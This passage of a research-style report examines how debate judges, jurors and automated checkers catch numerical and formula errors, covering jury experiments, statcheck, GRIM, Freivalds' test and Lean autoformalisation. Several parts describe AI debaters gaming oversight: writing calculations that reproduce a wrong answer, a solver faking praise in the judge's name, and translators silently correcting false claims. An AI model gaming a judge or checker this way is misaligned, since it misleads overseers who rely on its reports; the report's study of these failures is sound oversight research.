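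Only 26% of those who heard the evidence in words accepted a false statement of the first kind, compared with 78% and 86% in the two groups that heard numbers. But the false statements contained numbers, so people whose expert had given none could easily reject them. Words also conveyed less about the strength of the evidence. With the shoeprint, people convicted more often for a stronger match only when the expert gave the chance of a random match.

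The statistics had another limit that participants did not fully take in. Under cross-examination, the expert conceded that his statement covered only coincidental matches, not laboratory errors or planted evidence. Even so, people who heard of a stronger match thought a laboratory error less likely. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 1,000 cases, a coincidence rate of one in a million hardly matters, because the chance of a false match is still about one in 1,000. A debate judge could make the same mistake with any very precise figure that leaves out the largest source of error.

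Thompson and Newman also found that how researchers ask for an estimate affects how well people seem to use evidence. Some participants chose from a list running from "impossible" to "certain", with each step multiplying the odds by roughly ten. For DNA, they changed their estimates about as much as Bayes' rule required, given their own views on how likely a false match was. Participants who wrote down odds typically changed them by a factor of 1.5, when their own views implied a factor of about 98. Some of the apparent neglect of statistics in such experiments may therefore come from the answer form. The answer form is less of a concern in the blood-type study, where students could easily have written 92%.

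### Counts of people can mislead too

Counting the people who test positive makes the medical example much easier to follow. Thompson and Schumann tested whether counts also help jurors in a separate experiment with 144 students. The students considered a case in which a hair found in a robber's ski mask matched the suspect's. Half heard that there was a 2% chance of a match if the suspect was innocent. The others heard that 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million.

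| | Chance of a match if innocent | Percentage and number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate fits the prosecutor's fallacy | 16 of 72 | 3 of 72 |
| Estimate fits the defence attorney's fallacy | 6 of 72 | 12 of 72 |
| Estimate fits neither | 50 of 72 | 57 of 72 |
| Average estimate of guilt | 72% | 53% |

Giving students the number of people greatly reduced the prosecutor's fallacy. The defence attorney's fallacy increased, but that could be due to chance. However, the students' average estimate moved further from the right answer. Given their own estimates before the hair evidence, the right answer was 93% on average. Whether the count helped therefore depends on whether the measure is particular fallacies or the accuracy of the final estimate.

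The two kinds of count contain different information. In the medical example, the question is about the 981 people with positive tests, and the count shows how many of them are ill. The 20,000 people with matching hair include almost everyone in the city who would match, whether or not there is other reason to suspect them. Jurors would need a count that takes the other evidence into account, like the 1,000 imagined investigations, but Thompson and Schumann did not test one.

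A debater can mislead with an accurate count by choosing which people to include. Thompson and Newman cite work by Jonathan Koehler and colleagues showing that people give a DNA match less weight when the wording makes it easier to imagine someone else matching. Two debaters could therefore state the same match rate correctly but push the judge in opposite directions by wording it differently.

### Opposing experts often make jurors doubt everyone

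In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for keeping unsound science out of court. The Court expected cross-examination and opposing evidence to limit the harm from any that got through. Psychologist Margaret Kovera has spent much of her career testing that expectation, and she reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. Most of the flaws she studied concern how researchers produced a finding. They are closer to input errors than to arithmetic mistakes, because a juror has to decide whether to trust a figure rather than recalculate it.

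Jurors notice some of these flaws without help. In *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), 223 adults eligible for jury service read about a study of witnesses' memory. They rated a sound version of the study above one without a control group (a comparison group that shows what would have happened anyway). But they did not rate the sound version above one with a confound (another difference between the groups that could explain the result) or one in which the experimenter's expectations could have biased the outcome. Kovera reports other studies in which jurors missed even the lack of a control group.

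Cross-examination has helped jurors deal with missing control groups, but not with tests that are unreliable or measure the wrong thing. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* describes one of the failures, a 2019 experiment by Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Kovera with 192 mock jurors. An expert who had tested a student's intelligence first explained that a good test must be valid and reliable. Under cross-examination, she said whether the test's reliability was excellent or only average, and whether her own expectations could have biased the result. The jurors now had the relevant facts, as a debate judge might after a good objection, but did not use them to tell the good testing from the bad.

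Opposing experts have mostly made jurors more suspicious of expert testimony but no better at telling sound research from flawed research. In a 2008 study by Lora Levett and Kovera, a defence expert presented either sound or flawed research, and in some versions a prosecution expert replied. Jurors who heard a reply convicted more often whether the original research was sound or flawed, and it made no difference whether the reply addressed the research methods. In signal detection terms, hearing a reply seems to have raised jurors' threshold for believing an expert without improving their discrimination.

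General suspicion has different effects in a trial and a debate. When jurors in Levett and Kovera's study discounted the defence expert, the prosecution benefited. Doubting both debaters equally doesn't help a debate judge choose between two answers. The judge keeps their earlier opinion, which will often be wrong when the error is in a formula.

Opposing expert testimony worked better in a 2015 study by Angela Jones and Kovera, where the expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in a piece of research and why each one undermined the conclusion. Jurors then became more sensitive to the quality of the research. This is encouraging for quantitative debates, because an opponent could show the correct calculation beside the wrong one.

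In another mock trial, with 155 participants, a defence expert who explained the limits of an invalid hair comparison also led to more verdicts of not guilty, while instructions from the judge had no effect. But all the participants heard invalid evidence, so the expert could have either helped them tell invalid evidence from valid or made them more suspicious in general.

### A cross-examination that improved discrimination

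*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) provides the best evidence for adversarial procedure. In the experiment, 192 students, in 32 juries of six, listened to a case about a worker who blamed his cancer on industrial chemicals. Each side's expert presented a study of rats. One study had a control group, realistic doses and peer review, and the other had none of these. Lawyers questioned both experts about their credentials and fees. In half the trials, a lawyer also questioned the expert with the flawed study about its flaws.

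The table shows how credible jurors found each expert, on a scale from 1 to 6, before and after discussing the case.

| What the weak expert was questioned about | Strong expert, before | Strong expert, after | Weak expert, before | Weak expert, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and fees only | 4.64 | 4.76 | 4.88 | 4.36 |
| Flaws in the research as well | 4.52 | 5.07 | 4.45 | 3.52 |

When the lawyer had raised the flaws, discussion increased trust in the strong expert and reduced trust in the weak one. Jurors also became more confident in the right verdict. General suspicion would have lowered both ratings, so jurors seem to have become better at telling the experts apart. The ratings were almost equal before the discussion, which suggests that jurors needed to talk through the flaws before they changed their view of the experts. But in the AI debates that Carro and colleagues studied,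 discussion after the debate did not measurably improve accuracy.

Even so, only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the right verdict. About a fifth still had not agreed after half an hour, so roughly as many must have agreed on the wrong verdict as on the right one.

Salerno and colleagues also did not test how jurors respond to unfair criticism. The lawyer criticised only the weak study's methods, so jurors could have done well by distrusting whichever study was attacked. A stronger test would have included a spurious attack on the good study. Actual lawyers may attack sound studies too. When Kovera and colleagues asked attorneys how they would handle an opposing expert, 95% said they would try to exclude the testimony, whether the research was good or bad, and they planned to challenge the methods of a sound study as often as those of flawed ones. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained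 behaved similarly.

Some juries reached the right verdict partly for irrelevant reasons. Jurors who already favoured the stronger expert persuaded others more successfully when they also mentioned things like credentials and fees, although the researchers had made sure that these did not indicate which study was better. Still, about 80% of comments on the experts concerned the substance of their testimony.

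### How trials differ from AI debates

Real jurors discuss a case before reaching a verdict, while debate judges usually decide alone or by voting. The participants in Thompson and Schumann's and Thompson and Newman's experiments each decided alone, so in this way they were more like debate judges than real jurors. Thompson and Schumann thought discussion might either expose a fallacy or let the more persuasive fallacy win, but they did not test which happens. Salerno and colleagues found a benefit from discussion, but it may not carry over to a single judge.

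Trials also restrict what advocates can do. A judge can exclude evidence, witnesses testify under oath, and lawyers who lie risk their careers. An AI debater faces only the rules its developers can enforce. But court rules may also make jurors less careful. Palo Alto University's summary cites research in which mock jurors were less critical of scientific evidence in a trial than outside one, perhaps because they assumed a court would admit only valid evidence.

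The largest difference between jury trials and AI debates may be that AI debaters could be far more capable in general than their judges. An expert witness knows more than a juror about one subject, but neither witnesses nor lawyers are far more capable than jurors in general. A lawyer also presents a case to a jury once, while a debater in training can try thousands of arguments and learn which ones work. Thompson and Schumann's defence argument was four sentences long and was not developed through such training, yet it convinced two-thirds of the students who read it.

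## Checking arithmetic with machines and quick tests

A debate judge doesn't have to notice an arithmetic slip if a computer repeats every calculation. In the medical example, a debater claims that the test wrongly flags 89 of the 9,900 healthy people. If the debater must also write out the calculation, 0.09 × 9,900, ordinary software can run it and show the judge "stated 89, computed 891". The judge then doesn't have to guess which line to recompute. Numbered steps alone did not help in the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, but the judge there still had to check each step itself.

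### Turning a claim into a calculation

AI models began writing short programs to do their calculations in 2023, according to *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026). To use such programs in a debate, a checker has to extract the calculation from the argument, run it, and compare the result with the stated number.

A checker that has to extract calculations from ordinary prose can miss numbers in tables or in an unusual format. Making the debater supply the calculation avoids this but lets the debater choose one that reproduces the wrong answer. For example, a debater who wrongly stated that 9% of 9,900 is 89 could supply 0.009 × 9,900, which is 89.1. The judge would see "stated 89, computed 89" and could catch the error only by noticing that 0.009 is not 9%. Alternatively, the judge can write the calculation. In *Can External Validation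 Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), an AI judge writes and runs code to test a mathematical answer, but such a judge can also choose the wrong formula.

Software conventions can change the result of a calculation. For example, −5.25² is negative in the programming language Python but positive in Excel. Programs might also read a file that the debater has altered, or draw random numbers that change the result each time. A developer could prevent this by allowing only plain arithmetic, but then debaters couldn't use simulations.

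The comparison has to allow for rounding. The chance of illness in the medical example is 90/981, or 9.174%, and a debater who writes 9.2% has made no mistake. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, accept a number with d decimals if

|computed − stated| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d)

With one decimal, the two may differ by up to 0.05, so 9.2% passes and 9.1% fails.

Looser rules can let errors through. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes that a model link each number to an entry in a trusted database, so that the program displaying the answer can compare the two. One proposed rule rounds both numbers before comparing them. If the database gives economic growth as 5.7% and the rule rounds to whole numbers, it accepts 6%, as intended, but it also accepts 6.4%, which rounds to 6 as well. Nguyen and Bagci's rule would reject 6.4%.

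Rounded inputs can make a checker flag correct arithmetic. Suppose the test's false-positive rate is really 8.7%, and a debater prints it as 9% but correctly uses the unrounded rate to get 861 false positives. A checker that multiplies 0.09 by 9,900 would get 891 and raise a false alarm. It could instead allow for any rate from 8.5% to 9.5%, and so accept any count between 842 and 940. It would then accept 861 and still reject 89, but it would also accept a real slip such as 918.

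### Recomputing the numbers in AI-written papers

No one appears to have tested such a checker with debate judges. The best measurements come from research papers written by AI agents. Nguyen and Bagci had several of Anthropic's Claude models revise papers using raw experimental results. For each number, the agent wrote a short program that recalculated it from the raw data, and one line describing what the program computed. The program could not contain the printed number or read a data file that the agent had created or changed.

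Two Claude models then audited 300 of the numbers that agents had added or changed, without seeing the agents' programs. They agreed that 13 were wrong and 193 were right. A checker that reran the agents' programs caught 12 of the 13 wrong numbers and flagged 24 of the 193 right ones. An earlier version, which only looked for a matching value among the stored results, caught one and flagged 22. With the usual correction for small counts, discrimination (d′) was about 2.4 for the version that reran the programs and about zero for the earlier one.

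Even with recomputing, two-thirds of the flags on these numbers were false alarms, because wrong numbers were rare. People also recalculated 122 selected numbers by hand and found 16 errors, 14 of which the programs had caught. In both misses, the program had correctly calculated a slightly different quantity from the one in the text. In one, it counted 14 data series instead of the 12 distinct ones the text referred to.

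In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) help explain why looking up a value works so badly. They hand-labelled 256 numerical claims in AI-written papers. About four-fifths of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A check that the value existed somewhere in those files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

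Their own checker also tests whether the surrounding words match the source. Of the 85 claims it certified, human annotators judged 78 traceable to the right source. But it certified only 23% of all claims, and most of the rest were traceable too, so a judge using such a checker should treat an uncertified number as unchecked, not as wrong.

Nguyen and Bagci also tested whether it matters who starts the check. They planted 138 errors in 24 papers and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 revise each paper in response to a review.

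| How the check ran | Planted errors left per paper | Errors corrected, of 138 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 61 |
| The agent could run it if it chose | 2.96 | 67 |
| No check, but random refusals of edits | 2.71 | 73 |
| A stronger model audited the finished paper | 0.12 | 135 |
| Automatic message after each edit | 0.00 | 137 |
| Automatic refusal of edits that failed | 0.00 | 138 |

Offering Sonnet the check made almost no difference, but running it automatically removed every error. The agent corrected all but one of the wrong numbers and deleted the other. Other models left fewer errors when the check was optional, and Claude Opus 5.5 left none. People may need automatic checks too, since the judges in the code debates hardly used their search engine and most students with a faulty calculator never questioned it.

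This test favoured the checker because every planted error was in a number that already had a working program, and because training had not rewarded the agents for keeping false numbers. The agents corrected the errors even when told to protect the paper's main results, but a debater trained to win might learn to write calculations like 0.009 × 9,900.

Seeing an error may not be enough to change a verdict. When Nguyen and Bagci altered five numbers so that they contradicted the rest of a paper, more than nine in ten AI reviews quoted at least one of the altered numbers, but the reviewers lowered their scores by less than 3.5 points out of 100. Debate rules could specify what happens when a number fails a check, for example by requiring the debater to correct it before the judge reads on.

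### Quick tests a person can run

A judge without such software can still catch many slips by estimating. Since 9,900 is about 10,000, 9% of it is about 900, so a figure of 89 is about ten times too small.

Casting out nines is an old way to check arithmetic. The judge adds up the digits of each number, repeats this until one digit remains, and counts 9 as 0. Doing the calculation with these digits should give the same result as the stated answer once both are reduced in this way. In the medical example, 9% of 9,900 is 9 × 99. Both numbers reduce to 0, so the answer should too. 891 passes because its digits add to 18 and then to 9. 89 reduces to 8, so it must be wrong. The test works because 10, 100 and 1,000 all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder.

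Casting out nines misses reordered digits and misplaced decimal points because neither error changes the sum of the digits. A judge can also check the last digit. For example, the product of 9 and 99 must end in 1 because 9 × 9 is 81.

| Stated result (correct: 891) | Error | Estimate of about 900 | Casting out nines | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | Dropped digit | Caught | Caught | Caught |
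| 89.1 | Misplaced decimal point | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| 819 | Swapped digits | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| 892 | Wrong last digit | Missed | Caught | Caught |

Some wrong answers pass all three tests. For example, 801 ends in 1, its digits add to 9, and it is close enough to 900 to pass a rough estimate. But quick tests would have caught both of the smaller errors that most students accepted from the faulty calculator. 1,994 − 1,942 has to end in 2, so it can't be 60. And 6,766 ÷ 12 can't be 648, because even 12 × 600 is more than 6,766.

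For large tables of numbers, a random test works better. Multiplying two matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers, combines each row of the first with each column of the second. For two grids of 1,000 by 1,000, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. In 1977 Rusins Freivalds published a much cheaper way to check a claimed product. If a debater claims that A × B = C, the test goes as follows:

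1. The debater commits to all three matrices.
2. The checker makes a list r of zeros and ones by flipping a coin for each column of C.
3. The checker multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result.
4. The checker multiplies C by r. If this differs from the result of step 3, the claimed product is wrong.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the debater writes 51 instead of 50. There are four equally likely lists:

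| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

One trial misses a wrong product at most half the time, however large the matrices are. If an entry is wrong, changing the coin flip for its column changes the gap between the two results in its row, so the gap can be zero for at most one of the flip's two outcomes. Twenty independent trials all miss the error with probability at most (½)²⁰, less than one in a million. For the 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, 20 trials take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

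Freivalds' test is far stronger than checking entries at random, because each trial mixes many entries together, while a random check has to land on the one wrong entry in a million. The debater must commit to the answer before seeing the coin flips, or it could choose errors that cancel out.

People may also carry out the test incorrectly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* models a person who uses exact software to check the product of two 20 by 20 matrices. Under its assumptions, five Freivalds trials accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for multiplying the matrices directly. The five trials accept a correct product at least 91% of the time, slightly less often than direct multiplication, because each trial is another chance to make a mistake. These figures rest on assumed, not measured, rates of human error.

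### What automatic checkers found in published research

Psychologists have used a program called statcheck on published papers for about a decade. It checks whether three numbers often reported in statistical results agree, as they must: a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which usually depend on the sample size) and a p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. Pleunes (2025), in *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, gives the example of a test statistic of 1.96 with 30 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.059. Because 1.96 is rounded, statcheck calculates that the p-value could be anything from 0.0587 to 0.0600, so it accepts 0.059.

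In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. Half the papers that used significance tests had at least one inconsistent p-value. One in eight had an error that may have changed the conclusion about statistical significance.

Researchers disagree about how reliable statcheck is. Its developers reported in *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017) that it caught 85.3% to 100% of inconsistencies and passed 96% to 100% of consistent results, depending on the settings. In a 2017 postscript to *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), Schmidt used the same data to argue that the program catches only 52% of inconsistencies and that only 60% of its flags are right.

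These figures conflict less than they seem to. Statcheck failed to recognise 435 of the 1,120 tests in the data. Schmidt counts 29 inconsistencies that it caught and estimates that it missed 27, most of which appear to be in the unrecognised tests. If five of the missed inconsistencies were in tests that statcheck did read, it caught 29 of 34 in those tests, which matches the developers' 85.3%. Statcheck can also have a high rate of correct passes and still raise many false alarms, because only about 5% of the tests were inconsistent. Even a small error rate on the other 95% produced 19 false alarms, compared with 29 correct flags. The medical test produces mostly false positives for the same reason.

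In another evaluation, *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020), statcheck raised 29 correct flags and five false alarms and missed no errors, after the researchers had converted eight unreadable papers into plain text. Three of the false alarms involved p-values that the original researchers had adjusted because they ran several tests. Statcheck does not recognise such adjustments. Its developers accept that these can cause false alarms but found that they do not explain the high rate of inconsistencies in psychology. A flag also doesn't show which number is wrong. According to the manual *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, the mistake could be in the test statistic or the degrees of freedom instead of the p-value.

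Extracting results seems to be statcheck's bigger weakness. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024) objects that the program skips almost any result in an unusual format, including most results in tables. Pleunes had an AI model extract the results instead. It found 98.4% of the results in a subset of articles whose web versions contained every result, compared with an earlier estimate of 61.2% for the original program. Accuracy was still 97% to 99%.

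Some evidence suggests that routine checking reduces errors. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compared two journals that adopted statcheck with two similar journals that did not, using more than 7,000 articles. Inconsistencies fell considerably more steeply at the journals that adopted it. The journals chose whether to adopt the program, so other differences between them may have contributed.

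The GRIM test, created by Nicholas Brown and James Heathers, checks whether a reported average is possible. *Tools of the data detective* gives the example of 25 people who rate their mood in whole numbers from 1 to 7, with a reported average of 6.98. Their ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 174 gives an average of 6.96 and a total of 175 gives 7.00, so no set of ratings gives 6.98. A judge can do this check with a calculator. But *Statistical heartburn* explains that when averages are printed to two decimals, the test can find errors only if there are fewer than 100 people.

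*The GRIM Test* examined 260 psychology articles, of which 71 were suitable for the test. About half of those (36) contained at least one impossible average. The researchers obtained the data for nine of the articles and confirmed an error in all nine. Automating the test has proved hard. Pleunes' AI model often failed to find the average and the sample size in different parts of a paper, or to tell whether the data were whole numbers.

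Both checks compare the numbers in a paper only with one another. A debater who invents a consistent set of numbers would pass them.

### Trusting the software and its operator

A judge who relies on a checker has to trust the software and whoever runs it. A debater could also try to fake a passing result, as the solver in Kenton and colleagues' experiment learned to write praise in the judge's name. Solatorio's design prevents this because only the display program can add the "verified" mark, and it ignores any tick or "verified" that the model types beside a number.

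Software can also fail without anyone noticing. In early versions of Nguyen and Bagci's checker, three broken checks looked like passes: one did nothing when it ran out of time, one looked for the paper in the wrong folder, and one missed changes that the agent made by typing commands instead of using the editing tool. Nguyen and Bagci recommend logging every decision. A developer could also insert known errors occasionally and confirm that the checker flags them.

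The company that trains the debaters may also run the checker, and could rig or neglect it. The best protection is to show the calculation as well as the result, because anyone with a phone can repeat 0.09 × 9,900. This works less well for long programs that use private data, because outsiders would need access to the data, or at least a formal proof that the program meets its specification.

### When a passed check supports a wrong formula

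The debater who gives 90% as the chance of illness would pass an arithmetic check. The calculation is 90 ÷ 100, so the judge would see "stated 90%, computed 90%" and might trust the wrong answer more than without the check. The AI critic in the problem about handing out sweets similarly endorsed a correct sum that did not answer the question. Solatorio warns that users may take a mark on a number as a guarantee of the whole answer.

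No experiment appears to have tested whether a passed calculation makes people more likely to accept a wrong formula. The closest study is *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), in which 22 people checked claims in data-driven articles with an automatic checker. The checker was right about 44 of 45 sound claims but only 12 of 29 misleading ones, and it labelled most of the other misleading claims as verified. The participants were right about 42 of the sound claims and 15 of the misleading ones. They may have missed the same misleading claims without the checker, so these figures do not show that its verdicts misled them.

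Other studies show that people treat signs of checking as a reason to trust. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they included citations. Students in *Verified, not generated* (2026) saw a label on expert-checked AI study materials as a sign of credibility, partly because they knew the person who had done the checking. *Verified, not generated* also warns that such a label can keep its influence after the checking has become careless. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers. None of these studies involved a correct calculation with the wrong formula, but they make the objection plausible.

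An arithmetic check could also have the opposite effect, by freeing the judge to think about the formula. The wording of the result might determine which effect is stronger. A judge who reads "verified" may trust the whole claim, which is less likely if the result reads "arithmetic correct, formula not checked". *From Scores to Steps* (2025) separates arithmetic from formula when it grades AI models' medical calculations, checking the arithmetic on the assumption that the formula and inputs are right. Nguyen and Bagci's one-line descriptions could help too. If the judge saw "share of ill people who test positive: 90%" beside a question about the share of positive people who are ill, the mismatch would at least be visible.

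An experimenter could test this by showing judges sound arguments and arguments with formula errors, all with correct arithmetic. Some judges would see no check, some a "verified" mark and some the fuller description. A higher d′ in the last group would suggest that the description helped judges compare the formula with the question.

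## Checking the formula and the source of each number

A program that repeats calculations does not check the formula or the inputs. In the medical example, it would find no error in the calculations of either the debater who answers 90% or the one who uses an illness rate from a clinic. To catch these errors, someone has to check the formula against the question and each input against its source.

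### Four checks on a formula

One check is whether the units come out right. Suppose it costs $200,000 to screen 10,000 people and the screening finds 90 who are ill. A debater who divides 90 by 200,000 gets patients per dollar, which can't be the cost per patient. In the medical example, ordinary units don't help, because the right answer and the wrong one both divide people by people. Units help there only if the debater has to specify which people each number counts. The question asks for ill people with positive tests per person with a positive test, whereas 90% is the number per ill person.

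The error is easier to see in an extreme case where nobody has the disease. Every positive test would then be a false positive, so the chance of illness would be zero. The debater's formula would still give 90%, because it doesn't use the disease's prevalence. The table shows what the correct formula and four wrong ones give in three extreme cases.

| Formula for the chance of illness | Answer in the example | Nobody is ill (should be 0%) | Everybody is ill (should be 100%) | No healthy person tests positive (should be 100%) |
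|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 9.2% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| One minus the false-positive rate | 91% | 91% | 91% | 100% |
| Prevalence × detection rate | 0.9% | 0% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Prevalence alone | 1% | 0% | 100% | 1% |

Every wrong formula fails in some case, but a judge who tries only one case can easily miss the error. A formula that uses prevalence alone, for example, passes two of the three tests. An extreme case can also hide an error. In the program about branching diagrams that Elasky and colleagues describe, the wrong minimum for n points was n and the right one was 2n − 1. Both formulas give 1 for one point, but for three points they give 3 and 5.

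In a debate, the opponent can pick a case where the formula gives a wrong answer. The judge then only has to decide whether a positive test could mean a 90% chance of illness in a group where nobody is ill. Most adults could probably answer that, even though most of the German physicians surveyed in 1986 did not know how prevalence affects the meaning of a positive result. The general relationship may be harder to see than the extreme case.

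A judge can also expose the error by deriving the answer again with a different method. Bayes' rule and counting people both give 9.2%, not the debater's 90%. But two derivations can match because they contain the same mistake. Most of the physicians in David Eddy's informal study made the same mistake, and AI models from the same family often do too. Asking for a different method, such as counting people instead of combining percentages, is therefore safer than asking for a second opinion.

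The fourth check is to make each debater state what the calculation estimates, as in Nguyen and Bagci's one-line descriptions. An honest description of the 90% would visibly differ from the question. The debater could hide the mismatch by writing "of the people who test positive, the share who are ill" and keeping the calculation 90/100. But that would imply that only 100 people test positive, when 981 do, and the opponent can prove it by counting the healthy people whom the test flags. Asking for smaller steps normally doesn't reduce a formula error to a false number, but under this rule it does if the debater tries to hide the error.

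*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, finds that for numerical claims about real data, working out which measure a claim refers to is harder than the arithmetic. This supports putting effort into checking the formula and the source of each number.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A stricter rule would require the debater to prove that the answer follows from the inputs, in a language that a computer can check. In Lean, one such language, the debater would write a formal statement and a proof, and a small core program would accept the proof only if every step followed by the rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense while searching for a proof, because the checker will reject anything invalid. A judge who trusts the checker doesn't have to follow the proof, but still has to know whether the debater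 proved the right statement.

A formal statement lists premises and a conclusion. The debater's medical answer could become either of these:

- 981 people test positive and 90 of them are ill, so the share is 90%.
- 100 people are ill and 90 of them test positive, so the share is 90%.

The first statement is false, and Lean could check a proof of that. The second is true, so Lean would accept a proof of it. Lean doesn't check whether either statement matches the question in English, so the formula error is now in the translation instead of the calculation.

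The difference can be much harder to spot. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a certain kind of set reaches a maximum. All three are well formed, but only one is right. Another omits the condition that the set contains at least one point, which makes it false. In the third, the translator swapped the order of two phrases, like replacing "someone in this room is at least as tall as everyone" with "everyone in this room has someone at least as tall". The new sentence is trivially true, because each person is as tall as themselves. The third version of the theorem is trivially true for the same reason, and Lean would accept a proof of it as readily as a proof of the real theorem.

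A proof about a program may not cover whether its output is correct. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees apply to 239 points where a testing program feeds data into a library, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the programs are guaranteed to exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library could meet that guarantee and still calculate the wrong interest rate, and a program could meet it while printing a test's detection rate under the heading "chance of illness".

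### Translations that repair the mistake

AI models now do much of the translation from ordinary language into Lean. For a debate judge, the most dangerous failure is a translation that turns a false claim into a true one, because the checker then certifies a flawed argument. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) calls this silent correction.

Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions and had a model alter each one slightly to make it false. Eight systems translated both versions, and another program tried to prove or refute the translations. If it could prove the translation of a false step, the translator had almost certainly corrected the error. All four specialised translators did this often, and the one that translated correct steps best did it most often. The researchers suggest this is a side effect of training translators to produce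 provable statements. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected far fewer errors.

Some of the repairs were obscure. One step assumed that 3ˣ = 5, and the researchers had changed a 45 in it to a 51. The translator declared x to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false step became provable. A judge who saw only "proved" would have had no hint of this.

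*Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Gui, Yang and Shi, 2026) tested whether models translating whole proofs would preserve a change to one number or symbol. In one problem, the altered proof rewrote 4 as 5², and the translation changed it back to 2². Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the original number or symbol in more than 90% of the cases where the judge could identify whether the translation used the original or the altered version. The model had done comparatively well in *FaithformBench*, where it only had to state one step. Gui and colleagues asked for a complete proof that Lean would accept, which gives a model a reason to fix whatever doesn't work. They note that instructions to preserve errors might help.

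*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. The system was instructed to preserve a student's meaning even when it was wrong, but this did not always stop it from changing that meaning. In a common failure, a student forgot to swap a matrix's rows and columns, so the matrices' sizes were incompatible for multiplication. Lean rejected the line as written, so the system revised it until Lean accepted it.

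Translators also change correct statements. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5.2 on 227 statements from university textbooks. The agent could check its translations in Lean and revise them. This feedback greatly increased the number that Lean accepted as well formed, but nearly half of the additional translations failed the researchers' test of meaning.

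| Study | Text to translate | Translator | Translations that changed the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Textbook statements | Agent using GPT-5.2 | At least 54 of 198 (27%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Textbook statements | GPT-6 Astra | At least 1 of 214 (0.5%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Textbook statements | Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 3 of 218 (1.4%) |
| *LeanSide* | Students' correct steps | LeanSide | 18 of 1,038 (2%) |
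| *LeanSide* | Students' incorrect steps | LeanSide | 22 of 117 (19%) |
| Gui and colleagues | Proofs with one altered number or symbol | Five models not built for this task | 94% |
| Gui and colleagues | Proofs with one altered number or symbol | Two specialised systems | 58% and 74% |

The rows for Zhang and colleagues count only translations that Lean accepted as well formed, and those for Gui and colleagues count only translations in which the altered item was identifiable. The low rates for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 show that translation has improved greatly. These rates are minimums because reviewers examined only the translations that another model had rejected. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training. More importantly, nearly all the textbook statements were correct, and LeanSide's error rate was about ten times higher on incorrect steps than on correct ones.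 A low rate on textbook theorems is therefore weak evidence of how a translator will treat a debater's mistake.

Checking translations by hand is difficult too. When three people independently reviewed 69 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, each pair agreed on only 70% to 75% of them. In one disputed case, the textbook said that a non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version looked the same, but Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so a set containing only the zero matrix meets the conditions without containing the identity. A layperson judging a debate probably wouldn't notice this.

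It is safer to settle the formal statement before anyone tries to prove it. When Anthropic had a team of AI agents formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Lean checked the proof and a separate program confirmed that the statement matched the one already in Lean's library. For a debate, a developer could similarly have an expert define the chance of illness as the number of ill people with positive tests divided by the number of people with positive tests. Both debaters would then have to prove their answers under that definition, and the debater who claims 90% would fail. This takes an expert's time for each type of question and only works where an exact definition exists.

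### Attaching a source to each number

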